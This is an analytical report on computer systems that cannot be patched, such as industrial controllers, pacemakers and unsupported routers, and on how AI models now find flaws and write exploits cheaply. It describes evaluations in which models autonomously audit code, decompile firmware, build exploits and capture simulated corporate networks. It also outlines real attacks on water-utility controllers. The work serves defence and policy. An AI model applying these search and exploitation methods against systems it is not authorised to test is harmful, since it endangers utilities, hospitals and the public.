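# Protecting systems that cannot be patched as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery

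## What makes a system unpatchable?

An unpatchable system is a computer system whose security flaws nobody will fix, or whose owner cannot install a fix soon enough for it to help. Such systems run water pumps and supermarket freezers, monitor hospital patients, route office network traffic and take card payments. Their makers often built them to last for decades, but support for their software usually ends much sooner. Until recently many owners could rely on obscurity, because few experts had the skill to find flaws in an old controller and fewer had a reason to try. AI models have made that search far easier. In November 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that critical infrastructure contains a lot of unpatchable equipment, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches*.

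The owner of an unpatchable system can replace it, put protections around it, find someone other than the maker to repair it, or keep running it and accept the risk. Which option makes sense depends heavily on why the system cannot be patched.

### The basic terms, on a pump controller

The US company Rockwell Automation used to sell a small industrial computer called the MicroLogix 1100. It is a programmable logic controller (PLC), which reads sensors, such as the level gauge in a water tank, and controls machinery, such as a pump, according to a program that an engineer has loaded. Computers that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT).

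A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Researchers at an Indian technical institute found one in the small web server inside the MicroLogix. An attacker who can reach the controller over a network can make the server stop working by sending it traffic and abruptly breaking off the connection. Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 Product Web Server Application Vulnerable to Denial-Of-Service Condition* (2022) lists every version of the 1100 as affected. SecurityWeek described a second, more harmful flaw, in which specially crafted commands cause a fault that keeps the controller from running again, even after a reset. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case a script that sends those commands. Flaws that go unnoticed in a product, sometimes for years, are called latent flaws.

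A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. Other remedies leave the defect in place or take something away from the owner. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that only a patch or a newer version of the software eliminates a flaw completely while keeping every function. Rockwell lists the web-server flaw as "Corrected: No" in its notice and advises customers to switch the web server off, block its traffic at a firewall, or move to a different controller.

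End of support is the date after which the maker no longer looks for or fixes flaws. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US agencies CISA and the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it this way for edge devices, meaning equipment at the boundary of a network, such as routers and firewalls. Owners easily overlook that the maker has stopped looking for flaws, which makes a lack of newly published ones weak evidence that the product is sound.

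"End of life" is a looser term. State of Michigan's *Cyber Snapshot* uses it for products that the vendor no longer sells or maintains, and uses "end of support" for the end of patches and technical help. Rockwell's *Product lifecycle information* applies "end of life" once the company has announced a discontinuation date. For security, the end-of-support date is the more important one. Rockwell's product page for the MicroLogix 1100 controllers describes them as discontinued and directs customers to a newer line, so the wording matters little in their case.

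Attackers do not always need a software flaw. In late July 2026, attackers reached MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers at water utilities over the open internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set passwords that locked the operators out. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects that included lost water pressure and flooding (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). Rockwell Automation (2026) linked no software flaw to the campaign, and the intruders had set passwords on controllers that had none, so a patch would not have stopped them.

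The same machine often suffers from both kinds of neglect. The Dutch technology site IO+, in *If the steel survives the code* (2026), describes a supermarket that lost €100,000 worth of food when intruders set its cooling systems to 50 degrees. The controllers were exposed to the public internet and still used factory passwords, and their makers had released no security patches for years.

### Obstacles built into the device

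Some systems cannot be patched because their code is in read-only memory, which the chipmaker writes at the factory and no later update can change. In 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the read-only start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could correct that code only in new chips, so the affected phones will always have the flaw. The exploit works over a cable, so an attacker needs physical access to the phone.

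Other devices can receive new software, but their hardware limits what it can do. IO+ reports that Dutch grid operators are removing hundreds of thousands of smart electricity meters that still measure accurately. Their modems depend on the 2G mobile network, which telecom companies are shutting down, and no update can make them work on a newer network. Medical equipment faces a similar limit with post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) reports the security company Forescout's finding that only 6% of connected medical devices and 16% of medical operational technology can support it. Post-quantum cryptography is demanding, however, and a device that can't support it may still accept a small fix to its existing code.

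A flaw can also lie in the design, where rewriting a few lines of code does not help. Rockwell's larger Logix controllers use a cryptographic key to recognise the company's own engineering software. The key is poorly protected, and anyone who obtains it can pose as that software and take control. Rockwell disclosed the problem in February 2021 and says that no software patch can fully address it, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026). Attackers were exploiting it by March 2026. The flaw lacks a full patch even though Rockwell is still in business and answering its customers.

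Distance can also make a system hard to patch. The MicroLogix 1100 controller does not accept new firmware, its built-in software, over an Ethernet network. Someone has to connect to the unit on site with a serial cable, and because the update erases the pump program, they also need a current copy to reload. Utilities put controllers in places that are awkward to reach. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the equipment that staff had to disconnect during the July attacks served two water towers and several wastewater lift stations. A utility can get someone to a water tower by paying for wages and travel, but money is less help when the device is inside a patient's chest. When Abbott issued a firmware fix in 2017 for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, each patient who wanted it had to visit a clinic.

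### Obstacles of cost, contract and approval

The remaining reasons are human arrangements, which people can change. The most common is end of support. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese service that lets households check their home equipment for security problems. The service found 42 end-of-support models among its users' devices. They were QNAP storage units, NEC routers and Panasonic cameras, from model ranges sold between 2007 and 2016. All three makers still exist but have chosen to stop supporting these models. A maker can reverse such a decision, as Microsoft did in 2017 when it wrote a patch for Windows XP during the WannaCry outbreak, three years after support had ended. If the maker has disappeared, it can no longer provide a patch. Connected devices left without a maker are now called "abandonware", and *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) discusses their security.

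Even a firm that stays in business can lose a program's source code, the human-readable text from which the program is built. In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Equation Editor, a component of Office that dated from 2000. Analysts at the firm behind 0patch compared the old and new files and concluded that someone had edited the finished program by hand, because rebuilding it from source would have moved its parts around. Microsoft had most likely lost the source code or could no longer build from it. Two months later it removed Equation Editor from Office. Losing the source makes repairs slow and expensive, and the maker sometimes decides that another repair is not worth it.

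Certification can also prevent an owner from installing a fix, even when one exists. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) writes that systems in medical equipment, building management and chemical plants are often certified for only one defined set of software. IO+ reports that technicians still carry floppy disks into the cockpit of the Boeing 747-400 each month to load navigation data, because a modern reader would need expensive recertification. Airlines lose only convenience by keeping the disks, but the cost of recertification discourages security fixes in the same way.

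Some systems cannot be shut down for long enough to install a patch. Souppaya and Scarfone list waiting for a scheduled outage among the ordinary reasons owners cannot patch immediately. A US nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelling shutdowns, and some work on its control equipment has to wait for one. A patch could therefore go uninstalled for a year and a half, so whether the system is patchable in practice depends on how fast attackers can produce an exploit. A second controller that takes over while the first is down would remove this obstacle, but would add cost.

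Organisations also keep products that have lost support because they do not know they have them, fear that a switch will break something important, or have no budget for a replacement, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group. In a 2026 survey of European industrial firms, 55% of respondents said that protecting old systems costs less than replacing them, according to TechTarget's *51% of European OT firms hit by legacy Windows cyberattacks* (2026). That will be true for some of them, but the comparison depends on how often attackers succeed, and cheap exploits help them succeed more often.

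A single device can have several of these obstacles, so removing one by law or contract may still leave it hard to patch. If Rockwell resumed patches for the MicroLogix 1100, a small utility would still have to send someone to every pump house with a cable to install them.

### Schneier and Raghavan's classification

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan sort systems by whether they can be patched and by how easy it is to verify a suspected flaw, meaning to confirm that it is real and reproducible. They proposed this in April 2026, two weeks after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write exploits without expert guidance.

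Flaws in ordinary web applications that run in the cloud on standard components may be hard to find, but engineers can easily confirm them and quickly send out a fix. Flaws in household appliances and industrial equipment are easy to find even without powerful AI and fairly easy to verify, but hard or impossible to patch. In large distributed systems, where thousands of services interact, the main difficulty is verification, because engineers find many suspected flaws in the code but struggle to reproduce them or to tell real ones from false alarms.

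Schneier and Raghavan recommend wrapping anything unpatchable or hard to verify in a tightly controlled, regularly updated layer, such as a restrictive firewall. They think defenders will probably gain the advantage eventually, especially with phones, browsers and major internet services. For systems such as cars and electrical transformers, they expect patches to arrive too slowly in some cases, and perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

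Being able to verify a flaw easily helps whoever can act on the result. A browser maker can confirm a flaw and test the repair on the same day. The owner of an old pump controller that cannot be patched gains much less from confirming a flaw, while an attacker with a second-hand unit can try an exploit on it until it works. Easier vulnerability discovery therefore does the most harm to unpatchable systems whose flaws are easy to verify, including a great deal of industrial equipment.

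The classification sorts whole machines, but whether a machine can be patched can depend on the flaw. A Logix controller can take firmware updates for some flaws, but no update fixes its key problem. Schneier and Raghavan also treat unpatchability as a fixed property of the machine, although money, a new contract or a change in approval rules would remove several of its causes.

### How common unsupported systems are

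Nobody keeps a census of unpatchable systems. Most available figures come from companies that sell protection or replacements for old equipment, and the figures measure different things.

The security company RunSafe Security (2026) published a survey on hospitals in May. HIPAA Journal reports that 28% of respondents operate legacy medical devices past end of support, 38% have devices they are occasionally or frequently unable to patch, and 44% run end-of-support devices with known, unpatched flaws. Everyone in the 44% group also operates devices past end of support, so the 44% and 28% figures cannot share a base and probably refer to different sets of respondents. *Your Hospital's Tech Debt Is A Silent Patient Safety Crisis*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, cites a 2023 US health department report which found that 96% of hospitals ran end-of-life operating systems or software with known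 vulnerabilities.

The 96% is a share of hospitals, and the share of equipment is much lower. McKeon reported that Armis, which tracks devices on its customers' networks, found in somewhat older data that one in five connected medical devices ran an unsupported operating system. Oliver Wyman reports that in several regional health systems where it has worked, an average of over 30% of all IT assets are past end of life. These figures suggest that nearly every hospital has some unsupported equipment and that it makes up perhaps a fifth to a third of the total.

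In industry, TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (2026) reports that six in ten of 550 senior decision-makers in six European countries said legacy Windows makes up at least half of their OT environment. The responses come from the same survey as the cost comparison above. They are managers' estimates, and TXOne sells protection for such machines. Still, the survey followed Microsoft's decision to end support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which left more of the computers already in use unsupported.

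The evidence on network equipment is weaker. Cisco, which makes a large share of it, cites estimates that nearly half of business network assets worldwide were aging or obsolete around 2020, but concedes that the data are inadequate for comparing sectors or countries. "Aging" also includes equipment that still gets patches. More recently, the research firm VulnCheck examined 181 edge-device vulnerabilities that it added in 2025 to its list of those under attack. It tied 42.5% of them to devices at or probably past end of life, as reported in *Exploring Network Edge Devices* (2026). Cisco's Talos group found a similar share, nearly 40%, among the 100 vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Cisco rides 'Mythos effect' as AI threats age out old gear*. Both figures cover only vulnerabilities that attackers target, so the share of installed routers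 and firewalls without support could be much higher or lower.

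## How much has AI cut the cost of finding flaws in old systems?

Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, argues in *The End of Security Through Obscurity* that a shortage of expert hours protected most software more than any technical defence did. Sistany (2026) summarises and accepts this argument in *After Cheap Discovery*. Experts worked on products where a new exploit would sell for a high price, and other software was safe mainly because it wasn't worth their time. Automated search removes this protection by ending the shortage.

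Suppose an expert would need three months to find a usable flaw in an old pump controller, and a criminal group could make $20,000 from it. The expert's time would cost more than that, so nobody looks, however bad the code is. If a model can do the search for $500, the same controller becomes a reasonable target. Venture in Security's *How AI is actually remaking security* makes a similar point about the industry, which has long relied on obscurity while denying that obscurity counts as security.

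Chlipala expects defenders to benefit too, because they can scan their own code before releasing it or use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw. Both methods suit code that somebody is still developing. Chlipala leaves legacy systems for later work, while Sistany thinks they are the largest part of the problem. Sistany is surely right about systems that cannot be patched, because the owner of a discontinued controller gains nothing when the maker scans its next product.

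### Old flaws in public source code

Most of the published evidence concerns programs with public source code. The most detailed comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw or nothing. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

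The oldest flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash the machine over a network. OpenBSD is an operating system known for security and often used on firewalls and routers. About a thousand runs on it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have tested heavily for years, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model searched for several hours and found a 17-year-old flaw that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of certain file servers.

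People designed the search process but did not steer these searches after the first prompt. Contractors checked reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers, and their severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 reports.

Experts had already examined all three programs closely, so the results show that AI can find flaws that experts missed. Chlipala's argument is about software that experts ignored, and a better test of it came in October 2026. Cipher, an autonomous research system from the company Causal Security, found four flaws in the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), open-source software that laboratories use to run particle accelerators. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and an attacker can reach all four without logging in. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes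 Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS and needed three hours and 49 minutes.

Krell adds that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of flaws, so attackers and defenders both worked on well-known products. Chlipala gives a similar account. Krell doesn't say how much the search cost, and the search time excludes building Cipher. The EPICS maintainers have released a corrected version, but laboratories often leave their installations unchanged for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments.

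In November 2026 the security company Calif announced a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Its researchers had worked with GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model. The flaw had gone unnoticed for more than 12 years, according to *GPT-6 CyberでJavaに12年以上未発見の深刻な脆弱性を発見* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026). *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the researcher found the flaw in an hour, built an exploit in two more, and spent less than $200 on the model. A skilled person worked with the AI in this case, a combination Calif calls a "centaur hacker".

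Calif had told Oracle, which maintains Java, about the flaw a month earlier. Government agencies and large technology companies helped coordinate the fixes, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). Oracle released its patch on 17 November, according to Otto (2026) in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*. Only owners of supported copies could install it at once. Some owners of unsupported copies may not know that they have Java, because manufacturers build it into other products. CISA told organisations to look for these bundled copies, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. If a product's maker has stopped supporting it, its copy of Java keeps the flaw, and its owners are worse off than before Calif looked because attackers now know about the flaw.

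### A rough estimate of the saving

These cases allow a rough estimate for open-source code. If a researcher costs $15,000 a month (an assumed figure) and finds five flaws in three months, in line with Krell's description, each flaw costs $9,000. If Anthropic's OpenBSD search produced about 40 findings for $20,000, each cost about $500. The Java flaw comes to about the same, including the exploit, with $200 for the model and about $280 for three hours of the researcher's pay. On these assumptions, AI has cut the cost of finding a flaw by a factor of about 18.

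The true factor could easily be several times higher or lower. The OpenBSD figure is the better guide, because it includes the runs that found nothing. Companies announce their successful searches, so a figure like Calif's probably leaves out failures elsewhere. Neither estimate includes the cost of developing the tools, and the OpenBSD one also omits the cost of having people check the findings.

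Results also vary by program and by AI system. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, announced twelve new flaws. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* credits the company's AI system with finding all twelve. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) adds that humans choose the system's targets and oversee it but do not do the searching. Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stanislav Fort of AISLE says it found one low-severity flaw with an official catalogue number, one lesser bug and three false alarms. AISLE's system then searched the corrected version and found six more flaws. Fort has a commercial interest in the comparison, but those six flaws also received catalogue numbers. One clean AI scan therefore does not prove that an old system is sound.

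### Closed firmware and industrial controllers

For most old equipment, owners and attackers have only the compiled program, a long series of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists how well AI tools work on such code first among the unknowns. Schneier expects the tools will soon be good enough to find flaws using only a copy of the shipped product. He considers industrial software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants particularly vulnerable.

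Anthropic's tests support that expectation. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search it for flaws while checking it against the original program. The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware flaws that gave the team full control of smartphones. The team withheld the details because none of these flaws had a public patch at the time of writing. They also gave no costs or success rates for this part of the work.

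PentesterLab (2026) describes a case from August that needed little human skill. A researcher took a prompt someone else had used on WordPress, the website software, and changed the product name to JFrog Artifactory, which companies use to store software components. The researcher then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the decompiled code (source code reconstructed from the shipped program). Four hours later, Codex returned a complete way to take over an Artifactory server without logging in.

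Artifactory's code is usually easier to recover than a pump controller's. Much of it is written in Java, and compiled Java keeps many of the original names and much of the structure, so a decompiler can produce something close to the source. Controller firmware usually keeps far less. It may also run on an unusual processor, and some makers encrypt it.

Checking a suspected flaw is harder too. Anthropic's team could screen out false alarms in FFmpeg with a tool that developers normally build into a program when they compile it from source. Someone studying closed firmware often has to try the flaw on a real device, or write software that imitates one. A second-hand controller may be cheap, but a thousand copies of a model can't all test suspected flaws on it at once. Roland Lindsey of Finite State, a firmware security company, told The IT Nerd that most firmware has undetected flaws of the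 most serious kind and that "detection is now trivial." Lindsey offers no figures, and given the obstacles above, "trivial" is probably too strong for many old devices.

Some direct evidence on controllers comes from tests in which Claude helped exploit flaws in industrial devices. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on 1 September that Claude could also help hackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, covered the same tests and judged the situation "not disastrous just yet." In both accounts, AI makes an attacker's work easier, which is a weaker result than AI breaking into a plant unaided.

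Closed firmware has therefore become cheaper to search, but by an unknown amount. Neither the smartphone results nor the controller tests include a cost comparable to the $20,000 figure for OpenBSD. An owner who relies on the secrecy of old firmware is betting that the remaining obstacles to searching it will last as long as the equipment.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw does no damage until someone can exploit it, and some flaws are very hard to exploit. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. In the EPICS case, Krell describes Cipher corrupting the program's memory in a way an attacker could control. That is a long way towards an exploit, but it falls short of taking over an accelerator's controls.

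AI has improved faster at building exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could already find serious flaws, but it turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. The target was a test version of Firefox without some of its usual protections, so the figures are a better measure of the improvement between models than of the danger to ordinary users. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

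Good defences still stopped some of the model's attacks. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them from outside the machine, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take full control. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that are a hard barrier from those that only make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

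Many old controllers have few of the protections that stopped Mythos Preview on Linux, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one may need less work to exploit it. The model's FreeBSD exploit succeeded partly because several standard protections did not cover the affected code.

Attackers can also skip the search and start from a flaw that someone else has published. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Pixee (2026) reports that in July an AI model found a serious WordPress flaw for about $25, and that attackers were using it 72 hours after the patch came out. WordPress sites could install that patch, but a device that will never get one stays open to this kind of attack for the rest of its working life.

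### From an exploit to physical harm

Even a working exploit usually gets an attacker only one step into an organisation. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, therefore tested longer attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology. The institute notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three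 of ten attempts by May.

The institute had made these networks easier to attack than many real ones. It gave the model network access and told it to attack. The networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. These limits are less reassuring for the owners of unpatchable systems than for a bank, because a small water utility with a controller on the open internet may well have nobody watching for alarms either.

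To damage machinery, an attacker who controls a PLC also has to know what it is connected to, which readings are normal, and which safety devices will activate. The designers of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, knew those machines in detail. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant but set off a shutdown, apparently by accident, which led to their discovery. A model can supply textbook knowledge of pumps and valves, but the details of a particular plant are often in drawings and in its staff's memory.

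Causing disruption takes much less. The attackers who disrupted water utilities in July didn't need a new flaw or, as far as the published accounts show, much understanding of water treatment. Attackers need process knowledge mainly to cause precise or lasting damage, so an owner should not count on their lack of it to prevent an outage.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

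This is the best available evidence against the idea that AI has already given attackers a stock of secret flaws. It only partly reassures the owner of an old controller, who can't follow the usual advice to install patches. The owner can still take the device off the internet and set a password, and both would have helped in July. Attackers also don't need new flaws to break into a device whose published flaws nobody will fix. As attacks become cheaper and more persistent, more attackers will try.

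### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. How long that head start lasts depends partly on how soon there are comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but nobody can do that once the model is on the attacker's computers, so Schneier expects monitoring by AI companies to matter less and less.

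Other companies' closed models caught up quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the slower effect on old equipment, since attackers need time to adopt new tools and the rise that the National Cyber Security Centre reported began only in September.

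Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model in early December 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the hacking ability of freely available models still rose a great deal in one generation.

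Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Kimi is as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, open-weight models lagged by about seven months, but the hacking score alone isn't enough to tell whether it is. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If Kimi is one doubling short of Mythos Preview and open-weight models improve at that pace, they will catch up around the end of March 2027, nearly a year after the announcement. A lag of seven months to a year is therefore a reasonable guess, though the newest closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead.

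The National Cyber Security Centre also found that some attackers buy illicitly resold access to closed models, so they do not have to wait. For the rest, a year is short compared with the life of industrial equipment. A utility that plans to run a controller for another ten years should assume that for at least nine of them, anyone who can pay for the computing power will have a model as capable as Mythos Preview that no company can switch off.

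## What happens when flaws are found and cannot be fixed?

The makers and owners of old equipment can search it for flaws with the same AI models that attackers use. But finding a flaw without fixing it leaves the device vulnerable, and each additional person who knows about the flaw might leak or misuse it.

### Rescorla's question

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether researchers make anyone safer by looking for flaws. The usual justification is that a flaw does less harm if a well-meaning researcher finds it before a criminal does, and that each flaw researchers find leaves fewer for criminals.

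To test the first claim, Rescorla imagined a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher tells the maker, the maker releases a warning and a patch together, and attackers go after everyone who is slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these public attacks P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But there is some chance, r, that an attacker finds the same flaw independently. The attacker then exploits it in secret, at a cost S, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Telling the maker lowers the expected cost of attacks only if:

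r × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla tested the second claim against a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a program as it ages. Rescorla looked closely at four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline in any of them. Even on the reading most favourable to flaw-hunting, half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

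Thor Simon (2004), replying on a cryptography mailing list, objected that different people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla answered that this was an open question that had not been studied enough. Andy Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reported signs that researchers were depleting the flaws in OpenBSD. Ozment's later work on a larger data set, however, found that the depletion started later and went more slowly.

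Rescorla assumed that a patch comes out with the warning. Without one, the second claim fails, because finding a flaw in a controller does not remove the flaw. The calculation for the first claim also changes, because public attacks no longer die down as owners install the patch and can continue until the last device is scrapped. If that raises the cost of these attacks from $4 million to $19 million, disclosure pays only if r is above 95%.

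A warning still helps the owners who can protect a device without a patch, for example by switching off its web server. AI has also made rediscovery more likely, since many people now run the same few models over the same code. The Australian Signals Directorate says researchers have reproduced many of Mythos Preview's finds with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Reproducing a find is easier than making it, so this doesn't directly measure r, the chance of rediscovery, but r is very probably higher than it was in 2004. For an unpatchable device, r should cover only the time before the owner retires it. Keeping a flaw secret for a year is worth much more to an owner who will scrap the device within that year than to one who will run it for ten.

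### Faghani's queue model

Rescorla's inequality deals with one flaw at a time. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when AI finds many. Each system has a pool of U latent flaws. In each period people find a fraction λ of them, and AI multiplies that fraction by an acceleration factor k. A share θ of the finds are real and worth acting on, and these join a queue for repair. The repair team can clear at most μ flaws per period, so the queue stays under control only if:

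θ × k × λ × U < μ

If a company has 100 latent flaws, people find 2% of them a month without AI, and half of those found are worth fixing, then one flaw joins the queue each month. A team that can fix four a month has spare capacity until AI speeds up discovery by a factor (k) of 4. At a k of 8, eight flaws join the queue in the first month and it grows by four.

In software that is still changing, this rush eventually passes. As the pool of old flaws shrinks, arrivals slow to roughly the rate at which developers introduce new flaws, whatever the value of k. Faghani therefore separates the temporary shock of draining a large pool from the permanent workload that new code creates.

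For an unpatchable system, μ is zero, so no value of k is low enough and every flaw that joins the queue stays there. If the product's code is frozen, it also gains no new flaws, so the queue stops growing once it contains every flaw worth acting on. In this model, AI changes how soon that happens but not the final number of flaws in the queue.

Faghani also models the time between when an exploit is ready and when the repair is finished. If an exploit takes 30 days to write and a repair takes 43, the system is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the writing time to three days, the exposure roughly triples to 40 days. For an unpatchable controller with ten years left to run, the same speed-up adds only 27 days to nearly ten years of exposure. Its owner has more reason to worry about AI making flaws easier to find than about AI writing exploits faster, unless nobody would have managed to write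 the exploit without AI.

Too many reports also make a team worse at choosing which to handle first, so a serious flaw can wait behind trivial ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that some bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have already had to close because of backlogs, and gives curl's as an example.

### What the simulation found

Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k ranging from 1 to 10. As k rose, the backlog grew and attackers captured more of the network. Attackers did better in networks where a few hubs connected to many other machines, or where most machines were only a few connections apart.

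Faghani then compared two defences for a network dominated by hubs, with k at 8. One doubled the repair capacity. The other was segmentation, which divides a network so that each system can exchange traffic only with the few others it needs. The simulation modelled segmentation as a 60% cut in the strength of every connection. According to the paper's abstract, segmentation can limit the spread of a compromise in such networks better than faster repair alone.

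The paper's own results suggest the opposite. The risk score, which measures how much of the network attackers hold at the end, weighted by importance, was 0.828 with segmentation, 0.657 with doubled repair and 0.623 with both. The cascade size, or how far the compromise spread, fell from 0.838 with no defence to 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled repair. Faghani warns against concluding that segmentation always beats repair, but still maintains that risk stays high in this kind of network unless defenders weaken its connections. The figures give little support for this, since adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered the risk score by only 0.034.

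Repair probably did so well because, in the equations, a machine with fewer unfixed flaws is harder to attack both directly and from a captured neighbour, whereas segmentation helps only against attacks from neighbours. The simulated attackers also held a fifth of each of the three defended networks, weighted by importance, after about two of the 70 steps, and the equations include no way for defenders to win a machine back. Under those conditions, weakening connections through segmentation mostly delays the attackers. The networks are synthetic, and Faghani treats the results as a check on how the model behaves, so they are poor evidence of how much segmentation would help a real plant.

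Doubling repair capacity does not directly help old controllers that cannot be patched, but their owner still benefits when the ordinary computers around them are patched faster, because intruders have fewer routes in. A 60% reduction in connectivity is also a fairly mild form of segmentation, since an owner can disconnect a controller completely.

### A worked example for a frozen product

The following figures are invented to illustrate how much the rate of discovery matters. Suppose a discontinued controller has 20 latent flaws, and attackers find each at a rate of 0.01 a year. The combined rate is 0.2 finds a year, so the chance of at least one find within t years is 1 − e^(−0.2t), or 63% over five years. If AI lets attackers find flaws ten times faster, the chance is 86% in the first year, and the average wait for the first find falls from five years to six months.

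Now suppose that the maker still supports the controller, searches four times as hard as the attackers and fixes every flaw as soon as it finds one. Attackers then find one flaw in five before the maker does, or four of the 20. If AI speeds up both sides tenfold, attackers still find four first, but sooner. If the maker can't fix flaws, its search doesn't protect the device, and attackers can eventually find all 20, including those the maker found years earlier.

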